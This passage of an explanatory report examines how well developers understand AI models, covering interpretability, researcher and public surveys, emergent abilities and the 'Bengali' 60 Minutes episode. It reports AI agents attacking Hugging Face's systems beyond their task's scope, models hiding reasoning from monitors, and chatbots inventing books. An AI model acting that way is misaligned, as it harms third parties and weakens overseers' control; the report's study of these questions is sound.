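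These figures are shares of neurons, so they don't mean that researchers can now explain 96% of what the model does. Someone can know what every word in a contract means without knowing what the contract commits them to. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, similarly objected that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Nanda also thought that Cammarata had been too generous about what counts as a single meaning, and that the work didn't change the overall picture much. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

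Developers have also relied on a much easier source of information, the readable reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This may be getting less useful as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can therefore come to understand their models less even while interpretability improves, because the models keep changing.

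Amodei had hoped that interpretability would be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and expected something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. The 2027 goal is compatible with the team's new plan because it doesn't require explaining everything a model does. In one early exercise, a group at Anthropic secretly gave a model a flaw and asked other groups to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Unlike developers examining a new model, though, these groups knew there was a flaw to find.

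### Surveys of AI researchers

The people quoted so far mostly work on AI safety or run AI companies. Surveys cover a wider range of researchers, but they have rarely included a direct question about how well developers understand their systems.

The closest question is in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. AI Impacts asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand. Only 20% of respondents thought this was more likely than not.

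That is evidence that researchers did not expect the problem to go away quickly. But the question was about users and the AI's own explanations. A developer with special tools might know why a model made a choice even if the model explains it wrongly to users. The answers are also forecasts from 2023, before researchers had traced any answer like "Austin" through a commercial model.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticisms of the survey. Roughly one in seven of the about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited took part, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part because many seemed to come from the perspective of people who fear extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part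 and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that campaign on extinction risks. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction risk a concern, and that her team had tried to reach more people than in earlier years.

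Most of these criticisms are about the extinction questions. A question about explanations in 2028 doesn't require respondents to imagine a catastrophe, so the framing affects it less, though it has the same problem with who replied.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in 92 countries in the summer of 2024. They criticised AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.8% of answers were about black boxes, about the same as for privacy or inequality. One respondent wrote that "we still lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI." Another 1.6% of answers were about whether experts truly understand AI, while 5.4% were about the public misunderstanding it.

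These low numbers suggest that knowing about the opacity of AI doesn't automatically make it a person's main concern, since AI researchers are the people most likely to know about it. Each person could name only one top worry, so the other researchers may also think developers don't understand their models but worry more about something else, such as fraud. Existential risk came top for only 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers cared less than the British public about AI systems being able to explain their decisions. Still, researchers differ from the public in many other ways, such as having chosen to work on AI. The response rate was 7.6%, and most respondents worked in universities, not at the companies that build the largest models.

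For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers fell into two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that AI systems will be tools without goals, that humans can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to expect AI systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

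| Statement | Agree (all) | Average: safety researchers | Average: academics | Average: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
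| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages for safety researchers deserve little weight, although they look striking. Each is a whole number divided by seven, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

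Field suggests that some experts dismiss the risks because they don't know the arguments. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and the correlations were mostly modest. Knowing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Reading a short text about AI hardly changed participants' views, whichever text Field gave them.

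Field's survey doesn't show that experts disagree about whether people understand AI, because none of its nine statements was about whether developers understand their systems. The closest statement, on turning AI off, is about control.

### Is "nobody understands AI" a fair description?

Developers know how they trained a model, what went wrong along the way, and how the model did in internal tests. They can usually steer it through further training, and they can predict most of what it will do. For example, they have a very good idea of how a chatbot will respond to a request for a pancake recipe.

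On this view, people demand a complete explanation of every word only from AI. Nobody can say precisely why a novelist chose one adjective over another, but an editor who has worked with the novelist for years may still understand the writing very well. Engineers and scientists often work with principles and tests, and these have served AI developers well so far. Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intended. Hubinger is not complacent about AI but, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought that most current language models were "pretty well aligned".

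There is also some evidence that tests predict behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. The models that did better in tests also tended to do better with real users.

The slogan "We have no idea how AI works" is false if "how AI works" includes how developers make it and what it usually does. Amodei more carefully said that developers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why a model makes the choices it does. People who repeat the claim often leave out that qualification.

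The case is much weaker for rare or unfamiliar situations. In the same OpenAI study, models prone to reasoning about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in the tests. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave better when it can tell it is being watched. Here the tests understated how well the models behaved, but testers who can't predict which way their tests will mislead them don't understand the model very well. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

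Developers can sometimes explain AI behavior that they didn't foresee, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI had given a group of AI agents a set of programming tasks, and the agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios reports that investigators later read the agents' written reasoning. One agent had noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of the task, but also that the task was impossible and that other agents were attacking too. People could therefore explain what had happened fairly well, but only afterwards and only because the agent had written down its reasons. The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

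The novelist comparison also fails here, because an editor can rely on a lifetime of experience with human beings, who are broadly alike and change slowly. Developers have had only months with each new model, and hope that what they learned from the last one still applies. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that checking models for bad behaviour was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability.

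It's fair to say that developers understand how they make their models and can predict most of what the models do, but can't explain most individual outputs in terms of the model's internal workings or put reliable limits on what a model might do in a new situation. The lack of reliable limits matters most for AI takeover risk, because people don't expect a takeover to begin with a routine request.

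### Who gains from each way of speaking

Amodei said openly that Anthropic planned to use interpretability to win customers in industries that place a high value on explanations, and that it was investing in interpretability start-ups. He also argued that restricting exports of AI chips to China, a policy he had long supported for other reasons, would give interpretability more time to mature.

The claim that developers don't understand their AI systems can also be good advertising, because a product that baffles its makers sounds powerful. It might even help a company after an accident, since the company could plead that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Bengio and colleagues note that opacity makes it harder to assign legal liability when an AI system causes harm. Campaigners for regulation and AI safety researchers who need funding also benefit from the claim.

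Other people benefit from saying that AI is well understood. Andreessen Horowitz, which told politicians that recent advances had "resolved" the black box problem, invests in technology companies that regulation could slow down. Companies selling chatbots want customers to trust them. The business of Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, depends on models being hard enough to understand that people need help, but not so hard that the help doesn't work. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This may be because they profit from AI, or because they know more about it.

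None of this settles whether a statement is true. A drug company gains from saying that its drug works, and sometimes it is right. Statements are more informative when they go against the speaker's interests, or when people with different interests agree. Amodei wrote in his essay that banks and mortgage lenders had good reasons not to buy products like Anthropic's. Nanda works for one of Anthropic's main competitors and would gain from a breakthrough as much as anyone, but he responded to Cammarata's optimistic results by pointing out how much they leave unexplained.

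## Emergent and unexpected capabilities in AI models

Developers sometimes find that a new model can do something they didn't expect. Researchers call some of these abilities emergent, and journalists have adopted the word, usually for an AI system that seems to have taught itself a skill. Researchers use the word more narrowly, and they disagree about how often emergent abilities occur.

### Steady averages and sudden skills

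Before training a large model, developers can estimate quite accurately how well it will predict text overall. Its average error, called the loss, falls smoothly as they add data, computing power and parameters. They are much worse at estimating when a model will be able to do a particular task.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, illustrated the contrast with three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these sums right, so a plot of their scores would have been a flat line just above zero. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%.

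Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance to predicting the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day's weather. Addition makes up a tiny part of the text that a model learns to predict, so a model can get much better at addition without visibly changing its average performance across all the text.

They also describe a kind of surprise that doesn't involve a sudden jump but also becomes more of a problem as models get larger. People can type anything into a language model, and developers can't test every input first, so some abilities stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for them. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, had adapted GPT-3 for the game, but players found that with the right inputs they could get the model to discuss any topic.

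*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) gives the definition that most researchers now start from. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to a certain size, then rises well above it.

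One example comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training goal was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But a larger model was enough. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, kept the usual design and beat chance.

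This definition rules out predicting an ability by extending a line on a graph, but other methods might still work, and the ability may have an ordinary explanation. The model size at which an ability appears is not fixed either. Wei and colleagues point out that a smaller model might gain the same ability from better data.

### Ten tokens, all or nothing

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many sudden jumps in AI models' abilities come from how researchers score the tests.

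A model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p to the tenth power.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of tokens right out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
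|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

From the top row to the middle row, the model gets three more tokens right on average, and its score rises by about 11 points. From the middle row to the bottom row, it gets only 1.5 more right, but its score rises by about 49 points. Someone who looked only at the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

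Schaeffer and colleagues explain how a smooth fall in loss can look like a sudden jump in ability. If a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α per token, where c is a positive constant and α is negative, its chance of getting a token right is exp(−(N/c)^α). Its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly that number to the power L. This probability rises smoothly with N, but when L is large, it stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes before it climbs.

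Short tests make the improvement look even more sudden. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and researchers could easily conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in real answers aren't independent, so they checked the idea on real models. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when they gave credit only for perfect answers, but it improved smoothly with model size when they marked the same answers by how many tokens were wrong. Using more questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance.

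They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing ways of marking. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly. The other gives full credit if the option the model rates most likely in a multiple-choice question is correct, and none if the correct option came a close second. They also deliberately made image-recognition networks, which weren't known for sudden leaps in ability, appear to make them by marking harshly enough.

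Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that we could perhaps stop worrying about larger models gaining abilities unpredictably. His claim goes further than the results. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and in six tasks they found that the loss was improving while the score was still flat. But they couldn't use the loss to predict when the score would start to rise.

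### The jumps that remain

For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A bank needs every digit of a sum to be right, and a program that is 95% correct may not run. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises another problem, that researchers may find a measure that improves smoothly only after they have seen the jump and know which ability to look for. Even with such a measure, they may not be able to predict the score they care about. They could in the ten-token example, because a simple formula connects the two, but there is no obvious formula for passing a coding test.

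Some sudden jumps in performance also appear when answers aren't scored simply as right or wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured how much probability models gave to the right option on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Performance still rose sharply only once a model's loss had fallen below a certain level.

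Luck may better explain the remaining jumps. Training starts from random numbers, so two models with the same design and data can turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add, using hundreds of random starts. The models practised on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that also worked on longer numbers, and most of the others failed badly.

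Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, reset part of each at random, and retrained them on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they hadn't learned to reply in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero and others reached at least 25%. Above 20%, all 80 had learned the format. The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, so the scoring method can't have created them.

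A particular model can gain a skill suddenly even when the average success rate across training runs rises only gradually with model size. If 45% of training runs learn a skill at one size and 55% do at the next, the typical run goes from failure to success, although the chance of success has risen by only ten percentage points. Researchers rarely measure these chances because training a large model many times would cost too much. They usually compare one model of each size, so some of the apparent effect of size may be due to chance.

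Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change in the odds of a model learning a skill. Below a minimum size, none of their models could learn to add longer numbers. But most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum, so the size at which a skill usually appears is a poor guide to the smallest model that could have it.

Chance also affects when a model learns a skill during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used Pythia, a family of openly available models, with ten models at each size, each trained from a different random start. In one task, a model had to detect a repeating sequence of numbers and continue it. All ten models learned this at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned such skills earlier on average, though the timing varied from run to run.

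The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of scoring method explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training. They still don't know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how the model works.

### Forecasting a skill

If a skill depends on an earlier change inside the model, researchers may be able to use that change as a warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with induction, a model's ability to continue a pattern it has already seen. After reading the name "Marlene Okafor" once, a model with this skill will predict "Okafor" the next time it reads "Marlene". The model must first develop a component that looks back at the previous token.

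Howe studied 30 small language models with identical settings. The order in which the models formed a particular component almost exactly matched the order in which they later gained a particular skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. The component typically formed 975 training steps before the skill appeared, which gave a warning of about 15% of the training run.

Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which looking back one token was useful in itself. Ten models that couldn't acquire induction formed the component anyway, and the method gave a false alarm for all ten. A stricter rule requiring a combination of signs gave no false alarms.

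This is a good example of interpretability making a model more predictable. Developers could use the method to predict when an expected skill will appear, but it works only for skills that researchers can name and whose precursors they know, so it wouldn't help them foresee unexpected ones. Howe also tested it only on small models.

### What should count as emergence

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes four checks for claims that an ability is emergent. The claim is stronger if the jump in performance remains when researchers score the answers differently. The jump should also remain when they separate easy questions from hard ones, since an average over both can hide steady progress on each. Researchers should reword the prompt too, because a larger model may just be better at inferring the task from the prompt's examples. Finally, they should look for a change in the model's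 internal mechanism.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue for a stricter test of emergence. In physics and biology, they say, a system has emergent properties when people can describe and predict it without tracking all its parts. An engineer, for example, can predict how water will flow through a pipe from its pressure and mass, without knowing where each molecule is. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden change. To show it in a language model, researchers would need more than a surprisingly high score. They would have to find simpler representations inside the network that produce the model's abilities.

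Krakauer and colleagues use "emergence" for something that makes a system easier to predict, which is almost the opposite of its meaning in most writing about AI, where it means that somebody failed to predict something. They also note a third use, for any ability that developers didn't explicitly train a model to have. This third use, which caused the trouble on television, covers nearly everything a chatbot does, since pre-training only teaches a model to predict text.

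### Four kinds of surprise

When people say that AI does things its makers didn't foresee, they could mean a sudden jump in test scores, an ability discovered only after release, behavior that nobody intended, or progress faster than forecasters expected.

Only some copies of Qwen learned the multiple-choice format, which shows how a sudden jump can arise. The surprise here is about a score, and it may disappear when researchers change how they mark the test or retrain the model.

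A model can have abilities at release that researchers only discover later. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) examined PaLM about a year after Google announced it and found that Google's standard way of asking for translations had partly hidden the model's ability. Researchers normally named the target language in English, as in "Bengali:". When Briakou and colleagues wrote the name in Bengali instead, PaLM's score for translating English into Bengali rose from 27.8 to 43.5 on a 100-point scale. Much of the problem had been that PaLM often replied in the wrong language, and the change raised the share of replies in Bengali from 66.5% to 99.5%.

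Unintended conduct, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, is about what a system does rather than what it can do.

Progress can also be faster than forecast without any model behaving strangely. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. Some of this 13-year change may be due to different people answering, but it is large for surveys one year apart.

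### Google's model and Bengali

On 16 April 2023 the CBS programme "60 Minutes" broadcast a report on AI at Google. According to the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the presenter, Scott Pelley, called emergent properties the most mysterious issue. He said some AI systems were teaching themselves skills that nobody expected them to have. His example was a Google program that had "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know".

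James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that with very little prompting in Bengali the program "can now translate all of Bengali". He added that Google was now trying to reach a thousand languages.

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, then said that people in the field call one aspect of this a "black box". "You don't fully understand," he said, and you can't quite tell why a system said something or got it wrong. He added that researchers had some ideas and that their understanding was improving. Pelley asked why Google had turned the system loose on society if it didn't fully understand how it worked. Pichai answered that he didn't think we fully understand how a human mind works either.

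Critics quickly pointed out that the program had been trained on Bengali text. BuzzFeed News identified it as PaLM and reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, had found Bengali listed in Google's paper on the model. Bengali made up 0.026% of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens, or roughly 200 million tokens. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. M. Alex O. Vasilescu, an MIT researcher quoted by The Daily Beast, wrote that no AI could respond in Bengali unless its data included Bengali or an overlapping language such as Assamese or Hindi.

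Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesperson said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including English and Bengali, and had picked up the ability to translate between them and answer questions "on its own", without Google training it to do so.

That is a reasonable defence of what Manyika said, though not of Pelley's claim that PaLM wasn't trained to know the language. But PaLM had also seen translations. In *Sundar Pichai on stage at I/O 2022* (2022), a transcript of a speech to developers, Pichai said that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". A month after the CBS broadcast, Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, reported that PaLM's training data contained 43,046 such pairs. Across 44 languages they found more than 30 million pairs, which were there incidentally, in places like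 web pages that print the same text in two languages, rather than added to teach PaLM to translate.

To test how much these pairs mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained two smaller versions of PaLM with and without the translations they had found. Without them, the 1-billion-parameter model's score for translating languages such as French into English fell from 12.5 to 5.1 on a standard scale, while the 8-billion-parameter model's fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Larger models seem to rely less on ready-made translations, and PaLM was far larger than either. So it may well have learned a good deal from separate texts in each language, which would be impressive. But these results are for languages with much more training data than Bengali, and the researchers couldn't be sure they had removed every translation.

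*Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes* (Bjarnason, 2023) quotes a post by Bender, who remarked that a system's performance will of course be surprising "if you create ignorance about the training data". This may apply to Google too. Its researchers needed language-detection software to find the translations among hundreds of billions of tokens, and they published the count a year after Pichai's speech, so he may not have known about the translations when he spoke. Developers who don't know what is in their training data lack a kind of understanding that they could get by searching the data, and that has little to do with reading a model's weights.

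### What viewers could have concluded

Viewers heard the head of Google say that developers don't fully understand their systems. This was true, and few people were in a better position to say it. But just before that, viewers had been given the false example of a program learning a language nobody had taught it. They could easily have concluded that not fully understanding AI systems means the systems acquire knowledge from nowhere.

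Google trained a model on text that included Bengali, and people later found that it could use the language. Those who came across the phrase "adapted, on its own" could also have concluded that the program had decided to learn Bengali, since the phrase would naturally describe a student who chose to take up a language.

Other journalists interpreted the broadcast similarly. Quartz reported that one of Google's systems had taught itself Bengali without being trained to know it. Asia News Network's *Google’s AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* put the mistake in its headline, though the article mentioned that experts disagreed. The Blaze's *Google CEO admits he doesn't 'fully understand' how his AI works* combined in one headline the black box, the new language and an accusation that the system had made up data. These articles show how some journalists understood the interview,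 but not how many viewers believed the same thing or whether it worried them.

Earlier in the programme, Manyika had explained that the chatbot Bard just predicts the next word, as a person might follow "peanut butter and" with "jelly", and said that these systems aren't sentient. Some viewers who remembered this may have come away reassured, thinking that Google's staff knew exactly what they had built.

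The criticism could also mislead people into dismissing Pichai's remark about the black box as hype. Mitchell called the segment disinformation and said that a belief in "magic" properties served Google's public relations. Pichai's remark was about why a system gives a particular answer, and finding Bengali in the training data doesn't explain that.

### Which surprises matter for a takeover or a singularity

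Unintended conduct has the most direct connection to an AI takeover, because a takeover requires AI systems to act against people's wishes. Most of it still poses no takeover risk. During the "60 Minutes" report, Bard recommended five books on economics, and CBS later found that none of them existed. Google didn't intend that, but Bard wasn't trying to gain power by making up books. Unintended conduct bears on a takeover when a system gets access it shouldn't have, hides what it is doing or resists correction. The attack on Hugging Face is much closer to this than the made-up books are.

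A sudden jump on a test shows that a system can do something new, but not whether it will act against its developers. PaLM's ability to translate Bengali wouldn't have been a step towards a takeover even if it had appeared suddenly, because people wanted PaLM to translate. The same is true of most abilities that people discover after release.

Both kinds of surprise can matter indirectly if the ability is dangerous. Developers might find that a small model can't break into computers, then take fewer precautions with a larger one that can. Or their tests might miss the skill, and users might find it a month later. In either case, the developers will be less prepared if the model also tends to act against their intentions. A model that is good at hacking but does only what its users ask won't take over anything on its own initiative, though its users might use it to try.

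Progress that is faster than forecast is mainly relevant to whether a singularity will happen. It is weaker evidence for one than it may seem, because a forecast can be wrong even if progress isn't speeding up. A singularity would require progress to keep speeding up as AI systems got better at building their successors. Unexpected gains in AI systems' ability to do AI research would therefore be more relevant than unexpected gains in translation. Faster progress would also leave less time to prepare for an AI takeover, but it doesn't make AI systems any more likely to attempt one.

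Many people believe, correctly, that AI does things its makers didn't foresee, but some of those things are no reason to fear a takeover. Someone who agrees in a survey that AI does this may be thinking of a program that learned Bengali or of one that attacked another company. Unless the survey asks which, researchers can learn little from the answer about how worried that person is or ought to be.

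## Surveys of how people think AI works

Ruthenis had no hard data on how the public pictures AI. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research collected some by asking 2,301 American adults how chatbots learn and what they do when they reply. Searchlight's report was mostly about attitudes to AI, but the institute released the full dataset. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works*, used the data to find out how well people understood the technology.

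### Rules, databases and guesses

Most people knew what a chatbot is for, but far fewer knew how it works. In a multiple-choice question about what chatbots do, 86% said that they write and answer questions with text, and only 5% thought that they control robots.

| Question | Answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (correct) | 39% |
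| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does it do when it replies? | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

A third of people chose the view that Ruthenis attributed to the public, in which programmers write the rules. The most common mistake was to think that ChatGPT copies its answers from a database, which nearly half of Americans seem to believe. A commenter under Ruthenis's post had heard friends say the same thing.

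Older people tended to say that AI follows written rules, while the youngest adults were the most likely to know that it learns from text. College graduates and frequent users of AI also did better on that question. But using chatbots doesn't seem to help people understand how they produce replies. Mishra found that 27% of regular users chose the correct answer and 44% said the reply comes from a database, almost the same as in the whole sample. That isn't very surprising, since a reply looks the same whether the chatbot composed it or copied it.

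Some respondents were probably guessing. Only 6% chose the human in the background, so if guessers chose evenly among the four answers, they made up at most 24% of the sample, and at least 39% of respondents chose the database for some reason other than chance. But people who guess pick whatever sounds sensible, and a computer looking things up sounds much more sensible than a hidden person typing, so more of the database answers may have been guesses.

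The wrong answers also contain some truth. Developers do show a model examples of the answers they want during post-training, so the 23% who said that people typed in answers weren't completely wrong. Many chatbots can now search the web before they reply, so someone who has watched one list its sources has good reason to think that it looks things up, even though it doesn't find the exact answer in a database.

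### From the machine to its makers

Someone who believes that programmers wrote rules for a chatbot probably also assumes, as Ruthenis argued, that somebody understands it. The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database suggests much the same thing, because somebody must have put the answers there and built the program that fetches them.

On this reasoning, the belief that Ruthenis wanted to correct could be very common. When asked how AI learns, 56% chose an answer in which people wrote either the rules or the replies. When asked what AI does when it replies, 72% chose the database, the script or the human. But Searchlight and Tavern didn't ask these people whether developers understand their systems, and the answers they gave are weaker evidence of what they believe about that than they seem.

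A survey respondent who chooses "programmers wrote down rules" could still doubt that anyone at OpenAI can explain what ChatGPT does. They might think of it as an enormous pile of rules that thousands of programmers have added to over the years, some of whom have since left the company. Plenty of taxpayers similarly suspect that nobody understands the whole tax code, even though people wrote every line of it.

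The people who answered correctly may be just as mistaken about how well developers understand AI. A respondent could answer both of Searchlight's questions correctly, knowing that AI learns from huge amounts of text, and still assume that engineers know exactly what the model learned from it. The 39% figure therefore doesn't measure how many Americans know that developers only partly understand their systems.

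Some of the 39% may even have been right by accident. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a study of news and information based on interviews in the United States and India, found that people lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and used words for what humans do, such as "thinking" and "reading". The correct answer to Searchlight's question about learning was that AI "read" huge amounts of text. A person who imagines a chatbot as a well-read assistant would naturally choose that answer without knowing anything about training.

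### Polls that come close

No major poll of the public seems to have included a direct question about how well AI developers understand their own systems, but several pollsters have asked related questions.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33.3% at least somewhat disagreed, and the rest were neutral. People who agreed may well have been thinking of programmers giving the computer instructions, but they may also have been thinking of users typing requests to a chatbot. Both readings are about whether AI systems follow instructions, rather than whether anyone understands how they work.

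In the same survey, 24.5% of respondents agreed that these systems are transparent about how they produce content, and 46.3% disagreed. This question measures perceived transparency more than beliefs about developers.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, also came close to measuring whether people think AI developers understand their systems. One question began with the argument that AI companies "understand the technology best" and should therefore lead the development of safety standards. Only 24% preferred standards led by companies, and 62% preferred standards led by the government. The 24% is not necessarily the share who think the companies understand their technology, because people can accept that a company knows the most about its product and still want the government to oversee it, as with drug approval. Respondents could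 also believe that the companies understand AI better than anyone else but still don't understand it well.

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, asked 1,202 adults to rate arguments for and against various AI regulations. One argument was that the government should be able to look inside an AI program, at its training data and "how it was programmed", because testers see only the program's outputs and can't check every possible one. Of those surveyed, 78% found this convincing. An opposing argument was that what happens "under the hood" shouldn't matter if the program works, and that if it doesn't, the company itself can look into the training data. This was convincing to 59%, so at least 37% must have found both arguments convincing.

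Both arguments assume that someone who looks inside an AI system will learn what is wrong. The questionnaire left out the possibility that a company might look and be unable to tell, so the published answers can't show what the public thinks about it. Perhaps nobody thought of including it, or it seemed too complicated to explain.

An even larger share, 83%, were convinced by the argument that the government should regulate AI because it could harm millions of people, even in ways "we can't yet anticipate". Some may have agreed because the argument also compared AI with new drugs and chemicals, which the government already tests, rather than because the quoted phrase suggests that nobody fully understands AI.

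In a poll that ended on 1 June 2026, The Economist and YouGov asked Americans about five unattributed statements adapted from Pope Leo XIV and from prominent leaders and critics of AI. None was about what developers understand. Sixty-five percent agreed with Pichai's statement that AI will open up new ways of doing things that we can't imagine today. His remark on "60 Minutes" that developers don't fully understand their systems would have been much more useful here.

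Pollsters may have avoided the subject because it is hard to put into ordinary language. The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, avoids technical wording in its public surveys about AI. Its researcher Eileen Yam discussed those surveys on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A question about interpretability or the weights of a neural network would mean nothing to most respondents, and explaining the terms first would change what respondents know, so the poll would no longer measure what they already believed.

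Pollsters don't need technical terms to ask whether AI developers understand their systems. They could ask, "How well do the people who build chatbots understand why a chatbot gives the answers it does?", with the options "completely", "mostly", "partly", "hardly at all" and "don't know". They could also ask how well those people can predict what a chatbot will do, since respondents may answer that differently. It would help to ask the same about medicines or aeroplanes. If people think the makers of all these products understand them completely, their belief about AI developers comes from a general faith in experts and may have little to do with how they picture AI.

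### How well people think they understand AI

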